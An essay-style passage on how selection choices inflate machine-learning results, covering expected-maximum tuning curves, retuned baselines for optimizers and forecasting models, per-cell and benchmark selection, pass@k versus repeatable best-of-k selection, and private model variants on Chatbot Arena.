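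The team also reconsidered an earlier study's advice about ELMo, a model that supplies word representations to other programs. The study had recommended keeping ELMo's weights fixed instead of training them further on the new task. The curves supported this for budgets between about six hours and one day. With ten days, further training was better, and with less than two hours, a simpler set of word representations beat both.

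Such curves can also suggest how much tuning went into an old result. On SciTail, a set of science questions, the simplest baseline's expected best score reached its published value after two trials, while the new model from the original paper needed 20 to reach its own. These estimates depend on the range of settings searched. The original paper did not report that range, so *Show Your Work* used a guess.

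### Why the estimators disagree

The right-hand column of the table instead assumes drawing without replacement. Five scores form ten pairs. The higher score is 72 in one pair, 74 in two, 76 in three and 80 in four, so the expected best of two is 76.8. Drawing with replacement gives a lower figure because it can pick the same trial twice, which leaves only one score to choose from.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate with replacement is too low on average for any n above 1 unless all trials score the same. The estimate without replacement is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over many searches. In simulations based on real tuning results, they found that the bias could make the weaker of two models appear better when n was close to B. They also tested bootstrap confidence intervals, which researchers compute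 by resampling the observed trials. A resample can't include a score higher than the best one observed, although a new search could find one. With 50 trials, nominal 95% intervals contained the true expected best only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

The original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) that bias is only one part of an estimator's error. The unbiased estimate varied most from one simulated search to the next, and the estimate with replacement had the smallest average squared error. The team then ran 100 trials each of two text classifiers and repeatedly drew searches of 15 to 30 trials from those trials. The unbiased estimate led to the wrong choice of classifier more often.

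This last comparison set n equal to B, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, such as the 80 in the example. The result is therefore good evidence against ranking methods by their raw best scores, but it is little evidence about small values of n, where the choice of estimator matters less. With 100 trials, the curves looked roughly the same. Authors who publish all their trial scores let readers calculate either estimate. Neither estimate can show what would happen with more trials than were run.

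*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* proposed a similar measure in 2018. It ranks the runs by validation score and takes a weighted average of their test scores, using the same weights as drawing with replacement. It therefore estimates the test score that a table would report after n trials, while the 2019 curve estimates the best validation score.

### One set of runs, several rules

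*Quality, Stability, and Selection* (Pizzorno, 2026) measures how much the selection rule matters by applying several rules to the same runs. The runs come from programs that find groups in networks, such as circles of correspondents, where one person may belong to several. Pizzorno generated 360 networks with known groups and scored each program's answer from about 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for a perfect match. The baseline, Leiden, assigns every member to exactly one group.

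Under one rule, Pizzorno averaged each setting's scores over five seeds and reported the best average on each network. Pizzorno calls this the "matched protocol", but "seed-averaged selection" avoids confusion with matched seeds. Another rule was to report the best single run, whatever its setting or seed. Both rules use the correct answer for the scored network to make the choice, so both are hindsight selection. Two other rules avoid this. One uses the setting that worked best on other networks, and the other uses the program's documented default.

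| Program | Runs per network | Seed-averaged selection | Setting chosen on other networks | Default setting | Best single run | Best run minus seed-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSLOM | 520 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.558 | 0.605 | 0.013 |
| SLPA | 180 | 0.488 | 0.471 | 0.451 | 0.537 | 0.049 |
| Ego-splitting | 160 | 0.418 | 0.390 | 0.311 | 0.423 | 0.005 |
| CD-DAWN | 125 | 0.283 | 0.238 | 0.249 | 0.294 | 0.010 |
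| Leiden (baseline) | 45 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.521 | 0.581 | 0.010 |

Reporting the best single run added between 0.005 and 0.049. The largest increase was for SLPA, although OSLOM had nearly three times as many runs. This is probably because SLPA's results depend more on the seed. In a related configuration, on the networks with clearer groups, SLPA runs with different seeds agreed with one another at 0.46 on the same scale, compared with 0.91 for OSLOM. A correction based only on the number of runs would have been wrong for both.

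OSLOM was the only program to beat the baseline, Leiden. When Pizzorno chose settings by their seed-averaged scores on the same network used for the comparison, OSLOM led by a statistically significant 0.0209. When he chose the settings on other networks, the lead fell to 0.0134 and was no longer significant, and OSLOM scored higher on only 138 of the 342 networks where the two programs' scores differed. OSLOM had 104 candidate settings and Leiden had nine, so OSLOM's score fell more when the settings were no longer chosen separately for each network.

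Default settings involve no search, but they don't always give the most cautious comparison. Here they gave OSLOM a larger lead of 0.0368, which was also significant. Leiden's default suited these networks less well than OSLOM's did, and Leiden gained more from moving to its best setting. An untuned comparison also depends on how well the people who chose each default anticipated the benchmark.

The range of settings tried can matter more than the rule for choosing among them. On networks of 50,000 members with clear, overlapping groups, ego-splitting scored 0.196 at its default and 0.551 at the best setting in a range designed for networks of 1,000. When Pizzorno scaled the range to the network's size, ego-splitting scored 0.901, ahead of OSLOM's 0.852. But some conclusions held however Pizzorno chose the settings. On the smaller networks with clear, overlapping groups, OSLOM always beat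 Leiden, by between 0.08 and 0.13.

### What happens when researchers retune the baselines

Researchers in several fields have had to revise claims of progress after someone tuned the old methods properly. *Show Your Work* cites a 2018 study as evidence that heavier tuning alone can improve results. In that study, researchers ran 1,500 rounds of automated search on an LSTM, an older kind of language model. The paper also cites a large 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images, where competing variants showed no clear superiority even over baselines. In 2020, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim judged that several years of work on metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together, had produced real improvements that were marginal at best.

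The most detailed recent case concerns optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's weights based on its errors. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. Developers of newer optimizers commonly claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced much of this advantage to weak baselines. Many of the papers had copied AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the newer optimizers.

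Wen's team then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives in the same way. They varied one setting at a time, kept any improvement and continued until no change helped. They repeated this search for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the settings from smaller ones. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest models.

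Using identical settings for every optimizer would not have been fair either. The best weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so using the best value for one would handicap the other.

Careful tuning did not settle the ranking of the alternatives. Wen's team found that Muon, which adjusts whole matrices of weights together, was faster than Mars, a refinement of AdamW, but a study published at about the same time found the opposite. Wen's team attributes most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment. The other study's most extensive tuning used batches of at most 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Wen's team used batches of at least 400,000.

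Some gains have held up against tuned baselines. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a sequel that uses the same baseline setting, Muon kept an advantage of about 10% over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The sequel's own variant of Muon reached 20–30%, and its advantage grew with longer training. A test at 8 billion parameters also favoured the variant, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

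*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) shows how researchers can check a setting they did not fully tune. Muon leaves some weights to AdamW and so needs a second learning rate, which the researchers copied from their tuned AdamW runs. They tried three or four other values on models with 60 million parameters. The copied value gave a loss within 0.016 of the best, while Muon's lead over AdamW was between 0.03 and 0.20. Copying the rate could only have hurt Muon, so it can't explain Muon's lead.

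In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 configurations each of AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image-recognition tasks. They fixed the best configurations, retrained them with the same five seeds and used the test sets only at the end. When both optimizers processed the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs, by an average of 5% and 7% on the two language models and 12% and 26% on the image tasks. With equal training time, AdamW did better on both language models, because this version of Muon processed data at less than half AdamW's speed.

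The comparison also depended on how many configurations were tried. Akhtar's team calculated how far the best of a smaller random selection from the 23 candidates would fall short of the best overall, measured by validation loss averaged over training. With a single candidate, the expected shortfall was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With five it was 1.7% and 0.4%, and with ten 0.7% and 0.1%. Trying only one configuration is therefore riskier with Muon. These percentages apply only to the candidates the team included, and the team selected configurations using one seed, so a different seed might have produced different winners.

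I know of no comparable retuning study in reinforcement learning for language models, but tuning probably matters there too. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that two widely used algorithms, PPO and GRPO, needed more careful tuning than two simpler ways of training on a model's own answers. A hastily tuned PPO or GRPO baseline could therefore make a new method look better than it is.

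The nearest evidence comes from re-evaluating finished models. Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose re-evaluation of Open-RS appears above, found no significant gain for Still-3 and Light-R1, two other models trained from the same DeepSeek original. Two more, II-Thought and FastCurl, improved on the 2024 AIME mathematics test but showed no significant gain on the 2025 test. The team interprets this as overfitting to existing benchmarks. Such re-evaluations can't show how the training methods would compare after equal tuning.

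Some developers now state their tuning rules before such criticism arises. *TGRL* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method for language models, rules out retuning the new method for each benchmark, giving it extra sampled answers during training, and choosing its saved models by test score. These rules remove several hidden advantages, but they do not establish that each baseline ran at suitable settings. Unsuitable baseline settings were the largest error Wen's team found in the optimizer comparisons.

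## Choosing the best value cell by cell, and choosing which benchmarks to show

Most benchmark tables have several columns, so authors who tried several configurations must decide whether to use one of them for the whole row. Under a per-cell rule, they report the highest score from any run or configuration in each column. The mathematics score may then come from one learning rate and the reading score from another, in which case the row doesn't describe a single system that anyone could use.

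A row that combines several models is more defensible when authors tune a separate model for each benchmark on that benchmark's validation data, test each winner once and label the row accordingly. Anyone with labelled examples of a new task can repeat that procedure, but they can't repeat a per-cell choice based on test scores, because that requires the test labels.

### Four configurations and five benchmarks

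Suppose four configurations are equally good. Each has a true average of 70 points on all five benchmarks, and chance moves every cell independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. An invented but typical outcome looks like this:

| Configuration | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | Benchmark 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.9 | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
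| B | 69.1 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| C | 71.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| D | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Best in each column | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

Authors who fix the configuration in advance report 70.0 on average. Here, choosing the best whole row gives 70.5, and choosing the best value in each cell gives 71.0.

The expected-maximum formula predicts gains of this size. The highest of four normal scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best score in each cell adds 1.03 points to every column and to the row average. The average of five independent cells has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45 points. Choosing the best of four whole rows therefore adds 1.03 × 0.45 = 0.46 points, while fixing the configuration in advance adds nothing.

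Per-cell selection inflates results more because it chooses from a larger pool. Four options in each of five columns make 4⁵ = 1,024 possible rows, and per-cell selection picks the best one. Only four of those rows belong to a single configuration, so the reported row matches a real configuration in one table out of 256.

As columns are added, the inflation from choosing a whole row falls to 0.23 points with 20 columns and 0.10 with 100, but the inflation from choosing cell by cell stays at 1.03 points. The false lead also looks more reliable, because its standard deviation against an equally good baseline whose configuration was fixed in advance falls from 0.55 points with five columns to 0.27 with 20. The new method wins each column with probability 4/5, because four of the five interchangeable scores are its own, so it wins about 16 columns out of 20. A sign test, which calculates how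 often two equally good methods would split the wins so unevenly, gives p = 0.01.

Columns in real tables are seldom independent, because a lucky training run can raise a model's scores on several benchmarks at once. If a configuration's scores in any two columns have a correlation of 0.5, choosing a whole row from the five-column table adds 0.80 points instead of 0.46, and adding more columns can't reduce that below 0.73. Choosing the best value separately for each cell still adds 1.03 points.

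Roth's study of tabular data measured the effect of choosing a configuration for each dataset by its test score. The pool held 19 configurations of random forests, logistic regression and decision trees. On each of the 2,047 datasets, Roth compared the best of ten configurations on the test data with one picked at random. Choosing the best raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and AUC rose on 92% of datasets. Relative to its variation between datasets, the gain was as large on datasets with over 5,000 rows as on those with under 500, probably because some configurations really suited their dataset better.

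### When different tasks call for different settings

Researchers who use different settings in different columns can argue that tasks differ and that a single setting would handicap some methods. For example, programs that forecast electricity demand or traffic read a stretch of past values called the lookback window. Abdelmalak (2025) reports in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* that most studies of long-term forecasting fix one window for every model and dataset, usually 96 time steps, often without giving a reason. A method that needs a longer history will look worse than it is.

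*Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) makes a similar case about language models. Researchers often judge a collection of training texts by training a model on it with arbitrarily chosen settings, and the paper found that the choice of settings can change which collection appears better. It proposes judging each collection at its best setting from a shared pool. The experiments covered only two collections, so they show that the conclusion can change but not how often it does.

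The defence holds if researchers choose the settings without looking at the test scores and give the baselines the same freedom. If they meet only the first condition, the comparison is unfair. The 1-point standard deviation was split earlier into 0.6 points of lasting quality and 0.8 of luck. Under that split, choosing among four configurations on validation data, separately for each column, yields a real gain of 0.37 points. If the baseline had to use one fixed configuration throughout, those 0.37 points would be wrongly attributed to the new method.

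In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested the opposite case, in which everyone has the same freedom but uses the test scores. They compared eight models on each of five benchmarks, two using images or signals and three using language. For every model on each benchmark, they drew 30 fresh splits of the data and trained 30 random configurations per split, which made 36,000 training runs in all. From each group of 30 configurations, they picked one winner by validation score and another by test score. Picking by test score inflated the results on every benchmark, but the ranking barely changed when they did it for all eight models. As expected, comparing a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one was unfair.

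Giving every model the same freedom to choose therefore preserved their ranking but not their scores. But every model had exactly 30 trials, so the experiment did not test what happens when one method gets a longer search.

Researchers often tune on the data they report because they have no other data available. The organisers of several benchmarks withhold the official test answers, so researchers use the validation set both to choose a model and to report its score. Fregonara and colleagues list well-known cases. PyTorch's official example for the ImageNet image benchmark evaluates the model after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported its accuracy on the same examples. If researchers choose a checkpoint separately for each benchmark, a row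 of the table can combine scores from different points in one training run, just as it can combine scores from different configurations.

### Which benchmarks appear

Leaving benchmarks out of a table can produce a false lead even when authors run each method only once. Suppose two equally good methods each have one score on ten benchmarks, again with a standard deviation of 1 point per cell. If the authors show only the five benchmarks most favourable to the new method, its expected lead is about 1 point, roughly the same as per-cell selection produced. The new method would win on all five benchmarks in 62% of such tables.

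*Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) notes that people who propose a method naturally want to present it well. It cites several studies suggesting that they may, consciously or not, adjust both the method and the study that evaluates it, for example by reporting results on only some of the datasets.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration of how much the choice of tasks matters. It takes the scores of more than 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and recalculates the averages for smaller sets of tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

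Many of the models were variants of one design, so near-ties would have been common and the order of the top three would change easily with the choice of tasks. But only six of more than 55 models ever ranked first, so choosing tasks could not have put every model first.

The team found similar disagreement elsewhere. On a suite of 19 image tasks, they ranked 32 models by each task and compared each ranking with the one from the overall score. The average Kendall correlation was about 0.60, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 80% of model pairs on average. Some tasks correlated negatively with the overall score. On a benchmark of long texts and images, they compared eleven models on four sets of tasks that each left out one task. Three models came first on at least one set. In two collections of reinforcement learning tasks, the average correlations were 0.49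 and 0.54.

Authors have more freedom to choose which benchmarks to report when a field has no fixed suite. Dehghani and colleagues describe papers on Atari games, some of which used 49 games and others 57. Some papers tuned one configuration on the whole suite, while others tuned a separate one for each game, so their averages are not directly comparable.

One remedy is to choose benchmarks by a rule that doesn't use the models' scores. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, described each dataset by measurable properties such as its size and then selected small sets, for instance by repeatedly adding the dataset least like those already chosen. For time-series classification, the model ranking from five selected datasets had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all 112. That figure comes from the best of several selection strategies, so it is probably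 somewhat optimistic. On 30 recommender-system datasets, the strategies did little better than random selection, though random selection would still prevent authors from choosing benchmarks that favor their method.

### Metrics, missing results and averages

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, asked how far the ranking could move if every model's results stayed the same and only the analysis changed. They reused an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, tested on 18 datasets. They varied four choices:

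| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Datasets | All 18, or one of eight subsets defined by properties such as the number of patients |
| Metric | The integrated Brier score, which also checks whether predicted probabilities are accurate, or the C-index, which checks only whether patients are in the right order of risk |
| Missing results, where a method failed to run | Four ways of filling them in |
| Combining datasets | Mean, median, mean rank or number of wins |

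This makes 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 defensible analyses. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and four more ranked as high as second. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, uses no information about the individual patient, yet it once came third. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once.

Nobody would try 288 analyses in good faith, so the team also simulated a researcher who makes one choice at a time and keeps the option that most helps a favoured method. The researcher first chooses how to fill in missing results, then the average, the metric and the group of datasets. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank from the 288 analyses, and three more came within one place of it. One or two changes were enough for 11 of the 13.

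Ranks exaggerate the problem somewhat. Many of the methods performed almost equally well, and Nießl and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking hides how small the differences are. They suggest labelling the methods A, B and so on until the analysis is complete, so that the researchers can't favour one. They also suggest reporting how the ranking changes under other reasonable choices.

The metric and the datasets affected the ranking most in that study, but how much the metric matters depends on which metrics are compared. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) compared seven programs that detect unusual cases, such as fraudulent payments, and found that the metric had only a small effect and the seed almost none. Both of its metrics measure how well a program ranks unusual cases above normal ones, which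 probably explains the difference from the survival study. Authors who can also choose between the average score and the score on the group of cases with the worst results have even more freedom in what to report.

In the anomaly study, the datasets and the programs' settings mattered most. Across 1,016 combinations of datasets, metrics, settings and seeds, five of the seven programs came first more than 10% of the time. For each of these competitive programs, trying at most eight random combinations was enough to find one in which it won. The two weak programs did not benefit in this way, since one won only once and the other never won. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets, far more than most comparisons use.

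### Forecasting without a champion

Research on long-term forecasting combines most of these problems. Successive papers reported that their new models won most comparisons with earlier models by mean squared error: 87.5% for PatchTST, 93.8% for TimeMixer and 85.7% for TimeXer. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) retested these three on 14 datasets, along with iTransformer and DLinear, a much simpler model. They searched for settings in up to 40 trials, chose among them by validation error, and trained the chosen configuration with three seeds.

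No model won consistently. When the team ranked the five models on each dataset by their mean error over the three seeds, PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer tied with an average rank of 2.93, followed by TimeMixer at 3.00 and DLinear at 3.21. Ranking by each model's lowest error instead would have put PatchTST first at 2.71.

The team then showed how small changes in which results were included could produce a winner. Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer had an error of 0.57, below TimeXer's 0.71. Without MotorImagery, a dataset of brain recordings, the errors were 0.48 and 0.49. In another test with six datasets and four forecast lengths, leaving out one length at a time put TimeXer first twice, DLinear once and iTransformer once.

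Published tables contain similar choices. The iTransformer paper reported a win in 33.3% of individual comparisons. The share rose to 71.4% after the paper averaged results over forecast lengths and merged four closely related datasets, out of nine, into one average. Merging related datasets is reasonable, because otherwise they count four times, but readers need both figures to see how much of the lead depends on the averaging.

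BasicTS+, a large forecasting benchmark, also selected values cell by cell. It ran long-term models with four lookback windows and reported the best result for each. Every model had the same four options, so the rule need not favour a new method. Whether it makes the errors look lower than they should depends on whether BasicTS+ chose the window using test or validation results.

Brigato and colleagues built a model, iPatch, from parts of PatchTST and iTransformer to see whether a convincing claim was still possible. It had the best average rank of the six models, 3.07, and a paper could have presented it as the new best model. But a Friedman test gave no evidence that the models' average ranks differed by more than chance (p = 0.95). The team still claims that iPatch beats iTransformer, because it won on 11 of 14 datasets (p = 0.05). That is weak evidence, since six models form 15 pairs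 and chance alone would often produce one such result.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in a larger version of the study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, which extended the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks. This result does not show that all forecasting models are equal on every task. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) warns that lower average error on a fixed set of benchmarks is becoming the goal of the research instead of a means of judging forecasts.

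### Where the baseline numbers come from

Authors often copy baseline scores from earlier papers, which saves computing but also carries over whatever rule those papers used. DLinear's developers, for example, had warned that the model underfits with lookback windows shorter than 336 steps. Later comparisons gave every model a window of 96 for fairness, and paper after paper reported DLinear's error on a weather dataset as 0.195 or 0.196. Other papers tuned DLinear and reported 0.176, and Brigato and colleagues reached 0.168, 15% lower than their own untuned result. A new model could therefore beat the copied score and still lose to a properly tuned DLinear.

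Copying a baseline's published score can also put a new method at a disadvantage if earlier authors chose the baseline's settings on the test set and the new method is tuned on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues suggest that researchers could then tune the new method on the test set too and disclose this. Their results support this as a way to rank models after equal searches, but it leaves two inflated scores in the table. Rerunning the baseline with settings chosen on validation data takes more work but avoids the inflation.

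Even a generous treatment of baselines needs a clear description. *TVNet* (2025), which introduces a forecasting model, reports rerunning every baseline with several input lengths and keeping the best results so as not to underestimate them. But according to the caption of its main results table, the baseline results come from the original papers. Readers therefore can't tell which procedure produced the numbers that TVNet beat. Rerunning may have given the baselines more freedom than a single published setting allows, whereas copied results reflect the tuning choices made by each baseline's own authors.

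## Repeated attempts and private model variants

A language model can try the same task many times and produce a different answer each time, so whoever publishes its score has to decide how many attempts to allow and which one counts. Only some of these choices produce a score that reflects a system people can use.

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts to repair a program, runs its own tests on each, and submits the one that passes the most. This selection is repeatable because it uses only information that will also be available on the next task. A customer can do the same with a new bug, at about eight times the cost of one attempt. If researchers instead grade all eight attempts with the benchmark's hidden tests and count the best, they are selecting in hindsight, which the customer cannot do because a new bug comes without hidden tests.

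### Four scores for repeated attempts

| Score | How k attempts become one result | What it promises a user |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | There is one attempt | The chance that a single attempt succeeds |
| pass@k | The task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds | The chance that k attempts include a correct one, which the user must still recognise |
| Majority vote | The most common final answer counts | The accuracy of a system that costs k attempts |
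| Best-of-k with a selector | A test, a score or another model picks one attempt | The performance of that system with that selector, at the cost of k attempts and the selection |

Researchers often estimate pass@1 by averaging several attempts per task. This makes the estimate more precise, but pass@1 is still the success rate of a single attempt.

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the task's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out how often a random set of k attempts would contain at least one of them:

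pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Unlike pass@k, majority voting does not always improve with more attempts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. With enough attempts, the vote will almost always be right if the wrong answers vary widely, but almost always wrong if the model gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Pass@k approaches 100% in both cases. Voting also needs answers that can match, such as numbers, so it is of little use for choosing among long programs or aircraft designs.

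Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders. One model might always solve half of a benchmark's tasks and never solve the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving each task on any attempt. The first would lead by 50% to 40% on pass@1, but the second would lead by 98% to 50% on pass@8.

Whether the second model is more useful depends on how easily someone can recognise a correct answer. A proof-checking program rejects every invalid formal proof, so a mathematician can generate 100 attempts and keep one that passes. In that case, pass@100 describes a system the mathematician can actually use. Most engineering work has no such check, so pass@k is an upper limit on what any method of choosing among the same attempts could achieve.

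### What a selector recovered

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatable and hindsight selection on the same attempts. The benchmark, which the company Mercor published in November 2026, has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents can test their work on the cases they receive, but hidden cases determine the final score. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of what is attainable.

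Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. On 21 of the tasks, the team could score each attempt on the provided cases (the development score) as well as on the hidden ones. Across the resulting 294 model-task pairs, a random attempt averaged 25.8 on the hidden cases, the attempt with the best development score averaged 32.2, and the attempt with the best hidden score averaged 38.0.

Selection by development score therefore gained 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 7.6), about half of the 12.2 points that hindsight gained. The share varied greatly between tasks:

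| Task | Random attempt | Best development score | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on chess puzzles | 25.5 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| Aircraft design | 29.1 | 50.1 | 54.4 |
| Arranging a program's functions in memory | 43.9 | 51.2 | 66.0 |
| Shortening a database script | 19.4 | 20.2 | 30.7 |
| Detecting faulty bearings in new machines | 33.1 | 33.1 | 43.9 |
| All 21 tasks | 25.8 | 32.2 | 38.0 |

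The chess puzzles that agents could practise on resembled the hidden ones, so the development score nearly always identified the best attempt. On the bearing task, every attempt scored perfectly on the provided data, so the selector could not use that score to choose between them. Development checks were also weak on software tasks, where 134 of 896 attempts passed every check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads.

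Some of the gain from picking the best attempt in hindsight was luck with the hidden buildings. Cole and colleagues tested the attempts on 16 new concrete buildings that no agent had seen. The attempts chosen by development score beat those that had scored best on the original hidden buildings by 0.030, on a reward scale with a maximum of 1 (p = 0.031).

The development score would be a poor figure to publish because, even before any selection, attempts scored an average of 17.6 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones.

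Eight attempts are also expensive. One attempt by Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model, cost an average of $105 in usage charges, or about $840 per task for eight. That money may be better spent on one longer attempt. In a randomised test on five tasks, the team gave two models either one run with the full time limit or two runs with half the limit each, and submitted the half-length run with the better development score. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher. Even if the team had chosen the better half-length run in hindsight, it would have scored 3.4 points lower than the long run.

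### A table with mixed rules

Cole and colleagues print both the average attempt and the best of eight in hindsight, with separate labels. Their results for all 26 tasks show what could happen if developers mixed the two:

| Model | Average attempt | Best of eight in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6 | 68.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2 | 57.1 |
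| Gemini 4 Carbon | 32.8 | 51.0 |

When all models are scored the same way, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the next three by at least 9.9 points. But any of those three would appear to beat it if their developers compared their own best of eight with Fable's average of 54.6. Gemini 4 Carbon's best of eight would likewise exceed GPT-6 Astra's average. Selecting the best of eight in hindsight added between 13.7 and 18.3 points for the seven strongest models, more than Fable's 10.4-point lead over the runner-up.

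Comparing one model's single attempt with another's best of eight is a less serious problem if the selection is repeatable. Both numbers describe systems that people can use, and a reader can decide whether the gain is worth running eight attempts. But as with unequal tuning budgets, the gain comes from the eight attempts and the selector, and the rival model might gain as much from them. The selector's value also depends on the model. On three tasks about reconstructing machine parts, the Gemini 4 Argon attempt with the best development score did no better than a randomly chosen one.

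### Choosing among private variants

A developer can also test several variants of a model on a leaderboard and publish only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote.

A visitor to the site types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Counting wins would favour models that met weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

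πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A computer finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into points. On the conventional scale, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of contests that don't end in a tie. The method assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance.

Companies could enter unreleased models under codenames, learn their scores privately, and publish only the score of the model they released. As with reporting the best of several seeds, this inflates the published score to the extent that the variants' scores differ by luck.

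Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of these votes came from public releases, from which Arena had removed contests with private models. To find those models, the team collected 5,800 contests from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the codenamed models who had made them.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 private variants to Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their makers. The study period was also short and included a major Meta release.

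Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say their experience with the leaderboard prompted the study.

### The simulation and the experiment

The team simulated variants of a model with an average true score of 1200 and recorded the highest measured score as the number of variants grew. According to the main text, testing 20 variants raised that score by about 50 points, but the summary at the head of the same section gives about 100 points for ten. By the expected-maximum formula, these figures imply standard deviations between variants of about 27 and 65 points respectively. The simulation therefore shows that testing more variants raises the highest score, but not by how much on the real leaderboard. A second simulation showed that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer tests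 several variants.

The researchers also submitted real models. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each plus or minus about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

If the published ranges are 95% confidence intervals, the 17-point difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise. The 38-point difference between the larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it was probably real. The identical copies also provide a measurement of the noise, which the simulation lacked. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

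Private variants can give developers a further advantage by collecting the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena contests. These versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively, against a Meta model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with another language model as judge. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, which suggests that the improvement was specific to Arena's kind of question.

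The study also criticises how Arena retired older models. Arena officially listed 47 as retired, but the study found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in contests. Visitors' questions change over time, so a retired model's score reflects an older mixture of tasks than the scores of active models.

### Which objections the operators answered

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* first objects, correctly, that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation. LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That gain implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for variants that differ only by luck. The 22-point estimate above assumes noisier scores, as in Cohere's experiment.

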